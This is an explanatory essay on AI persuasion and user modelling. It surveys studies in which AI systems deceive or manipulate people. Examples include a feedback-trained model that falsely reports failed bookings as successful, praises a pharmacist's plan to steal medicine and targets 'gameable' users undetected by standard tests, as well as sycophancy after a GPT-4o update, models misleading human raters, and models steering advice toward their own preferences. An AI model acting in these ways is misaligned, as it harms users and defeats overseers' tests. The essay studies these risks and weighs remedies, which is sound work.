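Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reached a more worrying result than the Science study. They had 900 people hold short online debates with another person or with GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in about 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without them, it was not reliably more persuasive than a human.

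This doesn't directly show how much the facts added. Even if two versions of GPT-4 are almost equally persuasive, one can beat humans by a statistically significant margin while the other doesn't. The estimate is also much less precise than the one from the Science study, which had 85 times as many participants.

Studies of advertising have reported large gains from matching messages to personality. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, showed Facebook advertisements to more than 3.5 million people. Advertisements that matched a person's extraversion or openness to experience produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. Critics pointed out that Facebook's own software decided which users saw each advertisement, so the people who saw matching and mismatched versions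 may have differed in other ways.

The two results are less contradictory than they look because the studies measured different outcomes. If one person in 10,000 buys a product after seeing an ordinary advertisement, a 50% increase means one extra buyer per 20,000 people. In the Science study, 0.43 percentage points is about 5% of the average effect, but it is averaged over everyone in the conversation.

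They also made different comparisons. In the example with two loan arguments, a perfectly matched message beats a random one by 4 percentage points and a mismatched one by 8. An experiment that compares matched with mismatched messages can therefore show twice the benefit a lender would get from replacing random messages with matched ones.

How much knowing about a person helps an AI persuade them probably depends on the topic too. Many arguments about a tax or a railway appeal to facts that are relevant to everyone, but the best argument for a loan depends on the borrower's debts, income and plans.

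The kind of data also matters. A participant's age and party are weak clues to what would change their mind. In the revealed condition of MindGames, o3 was given something much closer to the full list of what the target knew and wanted. An assistant with years of someone's messages would have information somewhere between the two, and could also learn from which of its past suggestions they had accepted. A nine-minute trial with a stranger can't measure the effect of that history. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasion can be unusually effective within existing relationships, which their participants did not have with their partners.

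These trials also tested only what a persuader says to someone already in the conversation. A user model can help a lender decide whom to approach, and when. Suppose one borrower in ten is desperate enough to have a 30% chance of accepting a bad loan, while everyone else has a 2% chance. If the lender contacts 1,000 borrowers at random, 48 will sign. If a user model helps it find 1,000 borrowers of whom half are desperate, the same message will get 160 to sign, more than three times as many. A trial that randomly assigned those borrowers to two versions of the message would have found no benefit from personalisation.

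### Hidden objectives

A political persuasion trial counts a shift in opinion in either direction as a success, whether or not it is good for the person. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sahand Sabour and colleagues, 2025) instead studied whether an AI could move people toward choices that would harm them. The researchers randomly assigned 233 participants to a neutral assistant, one with a hidden objective of steering them toward a harmful option, or one with the same objective and a set of psychological tactics to use.

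In decisions about money, 36% of participants moved toward the harmful options after talking with the neutral assistant, compared with 62% when the assistant had a hidden objective and 60% when it was also given the tactics. In decisions about emotional problems, the figures were 13%, 42% and 42%. The decisions were hypothetical, so participants had less reason to be careful than someone signing a real loan. Still, the result suggests that the bad objective caused most of the harm, and that a list of manipulative techniques added nothing the model couldn't already do.

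The UK government's AI Security Institute, which employs several of the researchers behind the Hackenburg studies, has also studied other kinds of influence. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) sums up its trials with nearly 100,000 participants. AI systems were better than humans at deception, and leading models moved opinions by 12 to 16 percentage points. The institute also followed people who used relationship-seeking AI systems. Over time, they wanted more of the AI's company but enjoyed it less, and a moderately relationship-seeking AI produced the strongest attachment.

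Attachment keeps people in contact with a system for longer, which gives it more information for its user model and more chances to influence them. The finding about attachment suggests that a person's wish to keep talking is a poor measure of whether the conversations are good for them.

### Experts who followed a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports that an AI can influence people a great deal without any hidden harmful objective. In the study, 50 professional analysts evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with help from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They had to make four technical decisions and then recommend expanding the programme or ending it.

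Each decision had two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the example of measuring success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip settled which option the agent would favour for each participant and decision, but the participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers told the agent to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

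On the technical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A given option was therefore 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86% minus 14%). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin estimate in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the agent's lean also made analysts 53 percentage points more likely to switch from a position they had already taken.

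The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. But knowing which way the agent leaned on the technical decisions was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. This suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion mostly through earlier choices that looked merely technical. A loan assistant could do the same by comparing loans by monthly payment and then letting the borrower choose freely.

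When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they had not simply forgotten what they did.

A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so that choice wasn't tailored to the analyst. The agent may have adapted its explanations to each analyst during the hour they worked together, but the experiment didn't measure that. Both options were reasonable, so the analysts had little to lose by agreeing with the agent, and some may have done so without being persuaded. Experts might resist far more if the agent recommended something plainly wrong. The sample was also small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants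 had started, though neither problem would easily explain an effect of 72 pp.

### Effects outside the laboratory

Persuasion trials pay participants for their attention. The conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long discussing a policy with a chatbot designed to change their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. If one voter in 200 had such a conversation and moved by 13 percentage points, the average across all voters would change by only 0.065 points.

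The effects also fade. In the Science study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp when researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversation, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable when people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

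A fading effect is less reassuring when one decision has lasting consequences. The borrower has to be persuaded only until they sign. People who consult an assistant every day may also hear the same point many times, and it is an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. These people don't have to be paid to listen, because they came for advice.

Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting, but they make cause and effect harder to establish. Anthropic has studied how often its assistant's influence is disempowering, which it defines as reducing people's ability to form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgements and act on their values. It found the influence helpful in the great majority of cases. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that, among 1.5 million conversations with Claude,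 the researchers found signs of distorted beliefs about reality in about one in 1,300 and of distorted actions in about one in 6,000. At those rates, 100 million conversations would include about 77,000 of the first kind and 17,000 of the second.

These rates can't be compared directly with trial results, because a trial detects influence by comparing groups, even when no single conversation looks unusual. Someone reading the farming analysts' transcripts would have seen an honest agent making reasonable suggestions to experts who agreed with them, and only the coin flips showed how much of the analysis the agent had decided.

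## How training can reward changing people instead of serving them

An assistant can raise a borrower's satisfaction by giving them more of what they like, or by changing what they like to something that satisfies them more. If the borrower's satisfaction is the assistant's only reward, training will favour whichever method raises satisfaction more.

Suppose the borrower's assistant also suggests how to spend each evening, and its reward is the borrower's rating of that evening. The borrower enjoys cooking with friends and rates those evenings 5, so ten of them give the assistant a total reward of 50. It could instead fill the first three evenings with shopping videos and special offers. The borrower rates these evenings 0 but acquires a taste for online shopping and rates the next seven evenings 9 each. The total is then 63, so the assistant gets more reward by changing the borrower's tastes.

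By the borrower's original tastes, a shopping evening is worth only 1, and the same ten days are worth 7. The assistant may never have said anything false, and the borrower's ratings are sincere. Whether the assistant served or harmed the borrower depends on whether we judge by their original tastes or their new ones.

### When tastes can change

In an assistance game, the machine doesn't know what the person wants, but the person's wants stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ:

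T(s<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

This is the probability that the world will next be in state s<sub>t+1</sub> and the person in cognitive state θ<sub>t+1</sub>, given the current states and the system's action a<sub>t</sub>.

In one example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the first exposure lowers the AI's score by 100 points. But it also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at 100 points. If the AI plans for three steps or more and counts Bob's satisfaction at each step, its highest-scoring plan is to convert him.

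The best plan by Bob's original tastes is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to like them, but the best plan by his later tastes is always to show them, even if he stops liking them. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no plan is best by all the tastes the person could come to have. We can't tell from the numbers alone which tastes should count, since the same numbers could describe welcome influence, such as a teacher introducing a reluctant pupil to music.

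### Eight answers to whose tastes count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. The table describes them in terms of tastes, although the model also covers beliefs and emotions.

| Objective | What it rewards | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each day, judged by that day's tastes | Changing tastes can pay |
| Final | Every day, judged by the tastes at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
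| Initial | Every day, judged by the tastes at the start | It can lock in tastes the person would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Each day, judged by the tastes the person would have had without the system | It gives no credit for improving on those tastes, and influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but tastes must develop as they would have without the system | It may allow little except doing nothing |
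| Myopic | Today only | It ignores later harm |
| Privileged | Every day, judged by tastes chosen as the correct ones | Someone has to choose them |
| Unambiguous improvement | Plans that are at least as good as doing nothing by all the tastes the person could come to have | It may allow nothing except doing nothing |

Developers already make this choice when they train AI systems, usually without saying so. Training a video recommender on clicks resembles using the real-time objective. Chatbot training resembles using the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. In the evening example, the shopping plan scores at least 63 under the final objective, and it would score 90 if the borrower also came to look back on the first three evenings as worth 9 each.

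Judging everything by the borrower's original tastes would protect them here, since cooking scores 50 and shopping scores 7. But if the borrower had already been a compulsive shopper when the developers recorded their tastes, the assistant would keep them shopping even after they wanted to stop.

This objective can also give the system a reason to change someone's tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep pushing after he finds that he hates it, because only his original ambition counts.

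The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows some influence. A maths tutor could change a pupil's tastes, provided that both the old and the new tastes favoured the lessons. The objective fails when the old and new tastes conflict. Suppose that without any suggestions the borrower would watch television, worth 4 by either set of tastes, and that cooking is worth only 2 by the new, shopping-loving tastes. Cooking is then worse than television by the new tastes, and shopping is worse by the old ones (1 against 4). No mixture of the two passes either, because it would need at least three cooking evenings for each shopping evening to match television by the old tastes, and at most two and a half by the new ones. The assistant can't even suggest cooking, although the borrower would acquire the tastes that rule it out only through the assistant's manipulation.

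A developer could exclude tastes that result from manipulation, but would then have to decide what counts as manipulation, which philosophers disagree about. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective avoids such judgements. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose tastes count.

Their model also can't directly represent how people want their tastes to change, such as a borrower's wish to enjoy cheap evenings more. Those wishes are some of the best evidence of which influences a person would welcome.

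### How far ahead the system plans

Changing someone's tastes often costs reward at first, so it pays only if the system plans far enough ahead. If the change takes k days at a reward of 0 and then yields b a day, where serving present tastes would yield a, it pays when the number of days H satisfies:

H > kb / (b − a)

In the evening example, the threshold is 3 × 9 / 4 = 6.75 days. An assistant that plans for six days will suggest cooking, because that earns 30 and changing the borrower's tastes earns 27. If it plans for seven days, it will change the borrower's tastes, because that earns 36 and cooking earns 35. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for the real-time objective. Suppose a person can have two sets of tastes and can't go back once they change. If the system could earn a higher long-run average after the change than before it, a long enough plan will always include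 the change.

No single planning length removes every incentive for a system to influence people. Planning only a short way ahead rules out influence that takes many steps, but it can encourage other kinds. For example, clickbait raises engagement today but makes users trust later recommendations less, so a system that optimizes only for today's engagement will choose it. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

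### Finding the users who can be gamed

These examples use invented numbers, so they can't show whether real training would discover such strategies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Each round of their training went like this:

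1. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models.
2. The simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having a thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets for users, but the booking tool always failed and the users couldn't see the error. They gave low ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users described a temptation such as gambling or theft and rewarded the model for encouraging them. One user was a pharmacist who wanted to take medicine from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. The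 trained model called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

Most real users would not reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a population in which only some users were "gameable", meaning the model could win good ratings from them by harmful means. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

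In that experiment, the model could read a profile that hinted at whether a user was gullible. Follow-up experiments, in which half the users were gameable, removed or replaced this hint. In one, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target users who liked red. In another, the two kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The model learned to tell users apart because doing so raised its ratings, even though nobody had rewarded it for understanding them.

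The 20% figure also shows that errors in a user model can hurt people who would not have rewarded the harmful advice. Williams and colleagues expect both percentages to depend on how common gameable users are.

All the users were simulated, so the experiments can't show how often real training would have this effect. The booking tool that always failed was also artificial. But the researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to one small model.

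### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini check conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking. The filter missed many of these subtler conversations, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors.

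Standard tests did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples could even improve the scores without making the model much safer toward gameable users. These tests use general questions, but the model behaved badly only when it recognised a certain kind of person. Williams and colleagues compare this harmful personalisation to a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

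The models' written reasoning didn't stop them from giving harmful advice either. It almost always justified the advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. An overseer who searched the reasoning for hostile intentions would have found few, although some of it contained explicit plans to deceive users for their own good.

### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy, or telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is the everyday form of this problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an assistant that endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according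 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. This weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that the standard tests missed the problem, though some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. But users in a trial comparison liked it, which persuaded OpenAI to release it. User ratings are a poor way to detect sycophancy because they help to cause it. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thought that including any thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong (quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy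 Post Mortem*).

The episode confirms that optimising for user ratings can make a deployed model worse for its users, but not the more alarming result about targeting, because OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour.

### Why people reward agreement

Sycophancy continued after that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. If people approved of 40 actions out of 100, for example, the models would approve of about 60. The pattern held even when users described deception or illegal acts. The researchers had already tested 11 models for the study's first version in October 2025, so the figure doesn't describe the newest models.

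In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else. The first version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reported that participants nonetheless rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the behaviour that had harmed participants' judgement.

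The AI Security Institute's study of relationship-seeking AI, which followed 3,500 people for a month, suggests that ratings can also mislead over longer periods. Gausen reports that emotional conversations immediately improved people's mood but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. She warns that training on short-term preferences may select features that seem good at first but harm people later.

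Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in ratings becomes a larger bias in behaviour. In the standard idealised account of training on a learned reward, the trained model's probability of giving answer y to message x is:

π(y | x) ∝ π<sub>base</sub>(y | x) · e<sup>βr(x, y)</sup>

Here π<sub>base</sub> is the model's probability before this training, r is the learned reward and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose a borrower wrongly believes that a lower monthly payment makes a loan cheaper, and the original model agrees with such mistakes 30% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 73% of the time, the usual method of learning rewards gives agreement a reward about 1 higher than the correction. The trained model then agrees 54% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. If raters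 prefer agreement only 55% of the time, the trained model still agrees 76% of the time at β = 10.

The formula also implies that a model is less likely to agree with a mistake after training if it already knew the correct answer. If the original model had agreed with this mistake only once in 1,000 answers, it would still agree less than 1% of the time after training at β = 2.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from increasing. In the loan example, it would subtract 1 from the reward for agreeing. The model would still agree 30% of the time, so the correction leaves the original sycophancy in place. To apply it, developers need to recognise when a user's belief is false, which is easier when the belief is about the cost of a loan than when it is about a quarrel with a relative.

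### Learning to convince the raters

A model can also win over a rater by means other than agreement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether ordinary training on human preferences makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People with relevant experience then judged the answers. They had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

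| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (pp) | Rise in wrong answers that people accepted (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with judgements on similar answers | 6.0 | 24.1 (41.0% to 65.1%) |
| Questions, with general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 23.5 (46.7% to 70.2%) |
| Programs, with two simple tests | 14.3 | 18.3 |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. Without being asked to, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They had also learned to write programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually check for, and some faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote.

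The time limits matter, since judges with an hour might have caught many of the errors. But developers can't pay experts to spend an hour on every answer, and a borrower reading advice on a phone may spend less than three minutes.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers by probing the models' activations. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did no better than chance. Catching deception that was trained in deliberately is therefore weak evidence that a method will catch deception that training produces by accident.

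The model had no information about the individual raters here, so it could learn only tricks that worked on people in general. Williams and colleagues point out that training on users' own feedback removes this limit, because the model has information about the person giving the feedback.

### Advice that follows the model's own preferences

A chatbot can also influence people in a direction that neither they nor its developers chose. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, 2026) measured the preferences of five leading models in two independent ways and found them highly consistent. ("Preference" here means a stable pattern of choices and doesn't imply feelings.) When the models then advised simulated users on donations, all five gave advice that leaned toward their own preferences, even though some users had different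 priorities and nobody had told the models to act on their preferences. The models also refused requests more often when the requests concerned something they preferred less.

The preferences had little effect on how well the models worked. On a set of factual questions, two models were more accurate by less than 1 percentage point when the question involved something they preferred. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. The researchers found no effect on complex agentic tasks. A developer who tested only the quality of a model's work could therefore miss bias in its advice.

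The study used simulated users, so it can't show whether real people would have donated differently. But the experts who worked with Anthropic's agent usually chose the option that a coin flip had assigned it to favour. The coin flips picked each option about equally often, so the agent's influence largely cancelled out across the group, whereas a model's own preference would push all its users the same way.

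### What a reward for understanding users would add

Developers could add a reward for understanding users to any of these training methods. The rewards already in place would mostly determine whether this led to better service or more precise manipulation.

Suppose that encouraging a risky plan raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. If 2% of users are gameable and the assistant can't tell who they are, encouraging everyone would lower its average rating by 4.84 points, so it learns to give everyone sound advice. Encouragement raises the expected rating only when a user is more than 62.5% likely to be gameable. To reach that threshold, the assistant needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 82. Four independent clues, each three times as common among gameable users, multiply the odds by 81, which is slightly too little. A fifth such clue raises the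 probability to 83%, and the assistant starts encouraging that user's risky plans.

A reward for understanding users would give the assistant an incentive to look for the fifth clue. In this case, the assistant's ignorance was protecting the gameable users, and the added reward would remove that protection. If the assistant's main reward depended instead on how well users' plans turned out, it could use the same five clues to identify which users were easily led and needed more careful advice.

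The added reward might make little difference if training on ratings were already very effective, because that training would lead the assistant to learn whatever raises ratings. The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to tell users apart without a separate reward for doing so. The added reward matters more for knowledge that ratings wouldn't lead the assistant to seek. This might include a need the borrower has never mentioned, and knowing about it would improve the service if the assistant also had a reason to meet it. It might also include a weakness that the assistant had not yet learned to exploit.

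Keeping the user model up to date doesn't solve the problem of influence. Gârbacea argues that fixed models can't track changing preferences, so assistants should keep learning, for example from how people edit the assistant's work. The borrower who wants to stop shopping shows why this matters. But an assistant that had spent three evenings creating a taste for shopping would also detect the new taste, update its user model and serve that taste. The updated model would be accurate but wouldn't show that the assistant had caused the change.

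## Ways to use a model of people without manipulating them

Developers who want the benefits of a user model without the manipulation can limit the information a system has about people, change what it gains by influencing them, restrict the methods it may use, or show people what it has inferred about them. Each approach blocks only some of the ways a lender could exploit a borrower.

### Limiting what a system knows

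Kumar and Garrabrant's case for systems that don't model people is strongest in mathematics and science, where a program or a measurement can sometimes replace a human judge. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so knowing what mathematicians find convincing wouldn't help an AI get a false proof accepted. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that some existing research on supervising AI could carry over to this setting. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and for some tasks an independent program might replace the judge.

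A system that only proved theorems would have no information about which theorems people cared about, so people would have to work out how to turn its results into something they wanted. Kumar and Garrabrant also acknowledge that copying aspects of human thinking may be the best way to do some tasks well, and the copy could contain a lot of information about human preferences.

An assistant that talks to borrowers can't avoid learning about them, but its developers can limit how much it remembers. The assistant that learned to encourage risky plans did so when it judged a user more than 62.5% likely to reward it. Only 2% of its users were "gameable" in this way, and it needed five clues to identify one. If it found three clues in each conversation and then forgot them, its estimate would never exceed about 36%, and it would keep giving everyone sound advice. A limit on memory would also stop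 the lender's assistant from learning over several weeks which nights the borrower sleeps badly.

The evidence suggests that forgetting would help less in a single conversation. Personal facts added less than half a percentage point to persuasion in the largest political trials, so removing them would barely reduce an AI's persuasiveness. The model that Williams and colleagues trained could also identify gameable users from their replies alone.

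An assistant that forgets personal information may also give less safe advice. Kempermann and colleagues found that standard advice was often unsafe for vulnerable people, and that adding a few personal facts made it somewhat safer. A lender could therefore let its assistant use a borrower's income and debts to answer questions, but keep that information from the system that decides when to send offers. The borrower would have to trust the lender to maintain that separation.

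### Removing the reward for changing people

A developer can also leave the user model alone and remove the reward for exploiting it. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt describe a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). It starts from the kind of causal diagram that Carroll and colleagues use to find incentives. For the lender's assistant, two of the paths are:

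message → borrower's understanding → signature → reward

message → borrower's fear → signature → reward

The developer marks the borrower's fear as "delicate", meaning that the assistant must not use it as a means to an end. The assistant then gets credit only for effects that reach the signature by other paths. An ordinary objective is the expected reward E[R(a, F(a))], where a is the message and F(a) is the fear it causes. The path-specific objective replaces that fear with the fear a default message a<sub>0</sub> would have caused:

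E[R(a, F(a<sub>0</sub>))]

Suppose the default is a plain statement of the offer, and the assistant could also send a clearer explanation or a vivid description of debt collectors. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Message | Chance that the borrower signs | Chance if their fear had stayed at the default level |
|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | 30% | 30% |
| Clearer explanation | 35% | 35% |
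| Vivid description of debt collectors | 50% | 30% |

An ordinary objective favours the frightening message. The path-specific objective favours the clearer explanation, because the extra signatures won by fear no longer count.

If the developer marked the borrower's tastes as delicate, the same method would remove the assistant's reward for giving them a taste for online shopping. But it would also remove the reward for changes the borrower wants, such as learning to enjoy cheap evenings.

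Deciding what to protect is harder when the delicate thing is a belief. If the developer protects all of the borrower's beliefs, the assistant gets no reward for an honest explanation, because explaining works by changing beliefs. Protecting none of them would still let the assistant gain reward by leaving out the total cost. The developer would have to reward the assistant for creating true beliefs but not misleading ones, which requires a standard for telling them apart.

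The right-hand column of the table also can't be observed, since it shows how a frightened borrower would have decided if they had stayed calm. The assistant has to estimate it from a causal model of the borrower, so this remedy needs a better model of people than ordinary training does.

Even with perfect estimates, the objective only removes the reason to frighten people. The frightening message ties with the plain offer at 30%, so an assistant choosing between those two would have no reason to avoid the frightening one. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method suits only things that a system is unlikely to damage by accident. They support the method with mathematical analysis and toy examples, but a chatbot that influences millions of people in ways nobody has listed is a much harder case.

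### Writing down what counts as manipulation

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. One of these is Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that the company trained the model to act on the constitution's values.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lets Claude change people's minds with evidence, arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Companies that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not use it to manipulate their customers, for instance by creating false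 urgency.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbid the assistant from steering users to serve its own agenda, and they count concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as possible forms of steering. The rule applies to the models that Slama and colleagues tested, whose advice on donations leaned toward their own preferences. It applies less directly to our borrower, because the agenda in that case is the lender's.

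Written principles can cover situations that no diagram anticipates, and they can describe good influence as well as bad, but a model may not follow them. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 and was much less sycophantic. The two models differ in many ways, though, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the constitution contributed.

Progress has also been uneven. According to its card, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. If it rated the harm as low, it complied more often than they did when a deployer used the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to request a lie. In the loan example, the deployer is the lender, and a model that rated $2,200 over seven years as a minor harm might help the lender hide it.

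### Telling an AI to be accurate

A developer can also let an AI persuade people but limit it to the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. They then talked with an AI that argued for or against the theory, and rated the theory again.

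The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. The instructions allowed the AI to lie in the first two experiments and required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
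| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The instruction cut the AI's ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than 60% and hardly affected its ability to argue against them. It worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it gathered accurate facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the AI did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard version.

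The remaining effect is a reason not to rely on accuracy alone. In all three experiments, most of what the AI said in favour of conspiracy theories was true. It could still mislead by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a practice known as paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard version raised belief by 11.5 points. Fact-checking those claims one at a time would have turned up few problems.

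Requiring accuracy probably helped as much as it did because the theories were so poorly supported. An automated fact-check rated 91% of them false, so a model that had to stick to the truth soon ran out of good arguments. The lender has a much stronger case, because the loan does have a lower interest rate and a lower monthly payment. An assistant could repeat those two facts repeatedly without breaking the accuracy rule.

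A stricter rule would be based on what the borrower ends up believing. In the earlier example, borrowers had a 90% chance of understanding the full cost after one message and a 20% chance after the other. Requiring at least 80% would exclude the second message, even though everything in it was true. The assistant would then use its user model to check that people understood. But if it were still rewarded for signatures, training could favour an assistant that overestimated how much they understood. A safer check is to ask the borrower to state the total cost before signing.

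The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their normal safeguards, and again allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. About 41% of Claude's claims for the theories were false, as were more than 80% of Gemini's and Grok's. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published principles on honesty, yet their models behaved in opposite ways, so a written principle is a poor guide to what a model will do. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

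The experiments also suggest a way to undo manipulation after it happens. In the first experiment, a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief in the theory dropped to about 6 points below where it had started. A similar correction could help the borrower if it came before they signed. For example, an independent assistant could review the lender's offer and point out what it left out.

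### Showing people what the system has inferred

If the borrower could see the assistant's user model, they could correct its mistakes and watch for attempts to exploit it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read a chatbot's model of its users and displayed the results beside the conversation. The dashboard showed the chatbot's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which changed as the conversation went on. If a user changed a guess, the program altered the chatbot's activations to match.

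In a study with 19 people, participants liked seeing the guesses and felt more in control. The dashboard also helped them notice biased answers. The study was too small to generalize much from, and it didn't test whether users became harder to manipulate.

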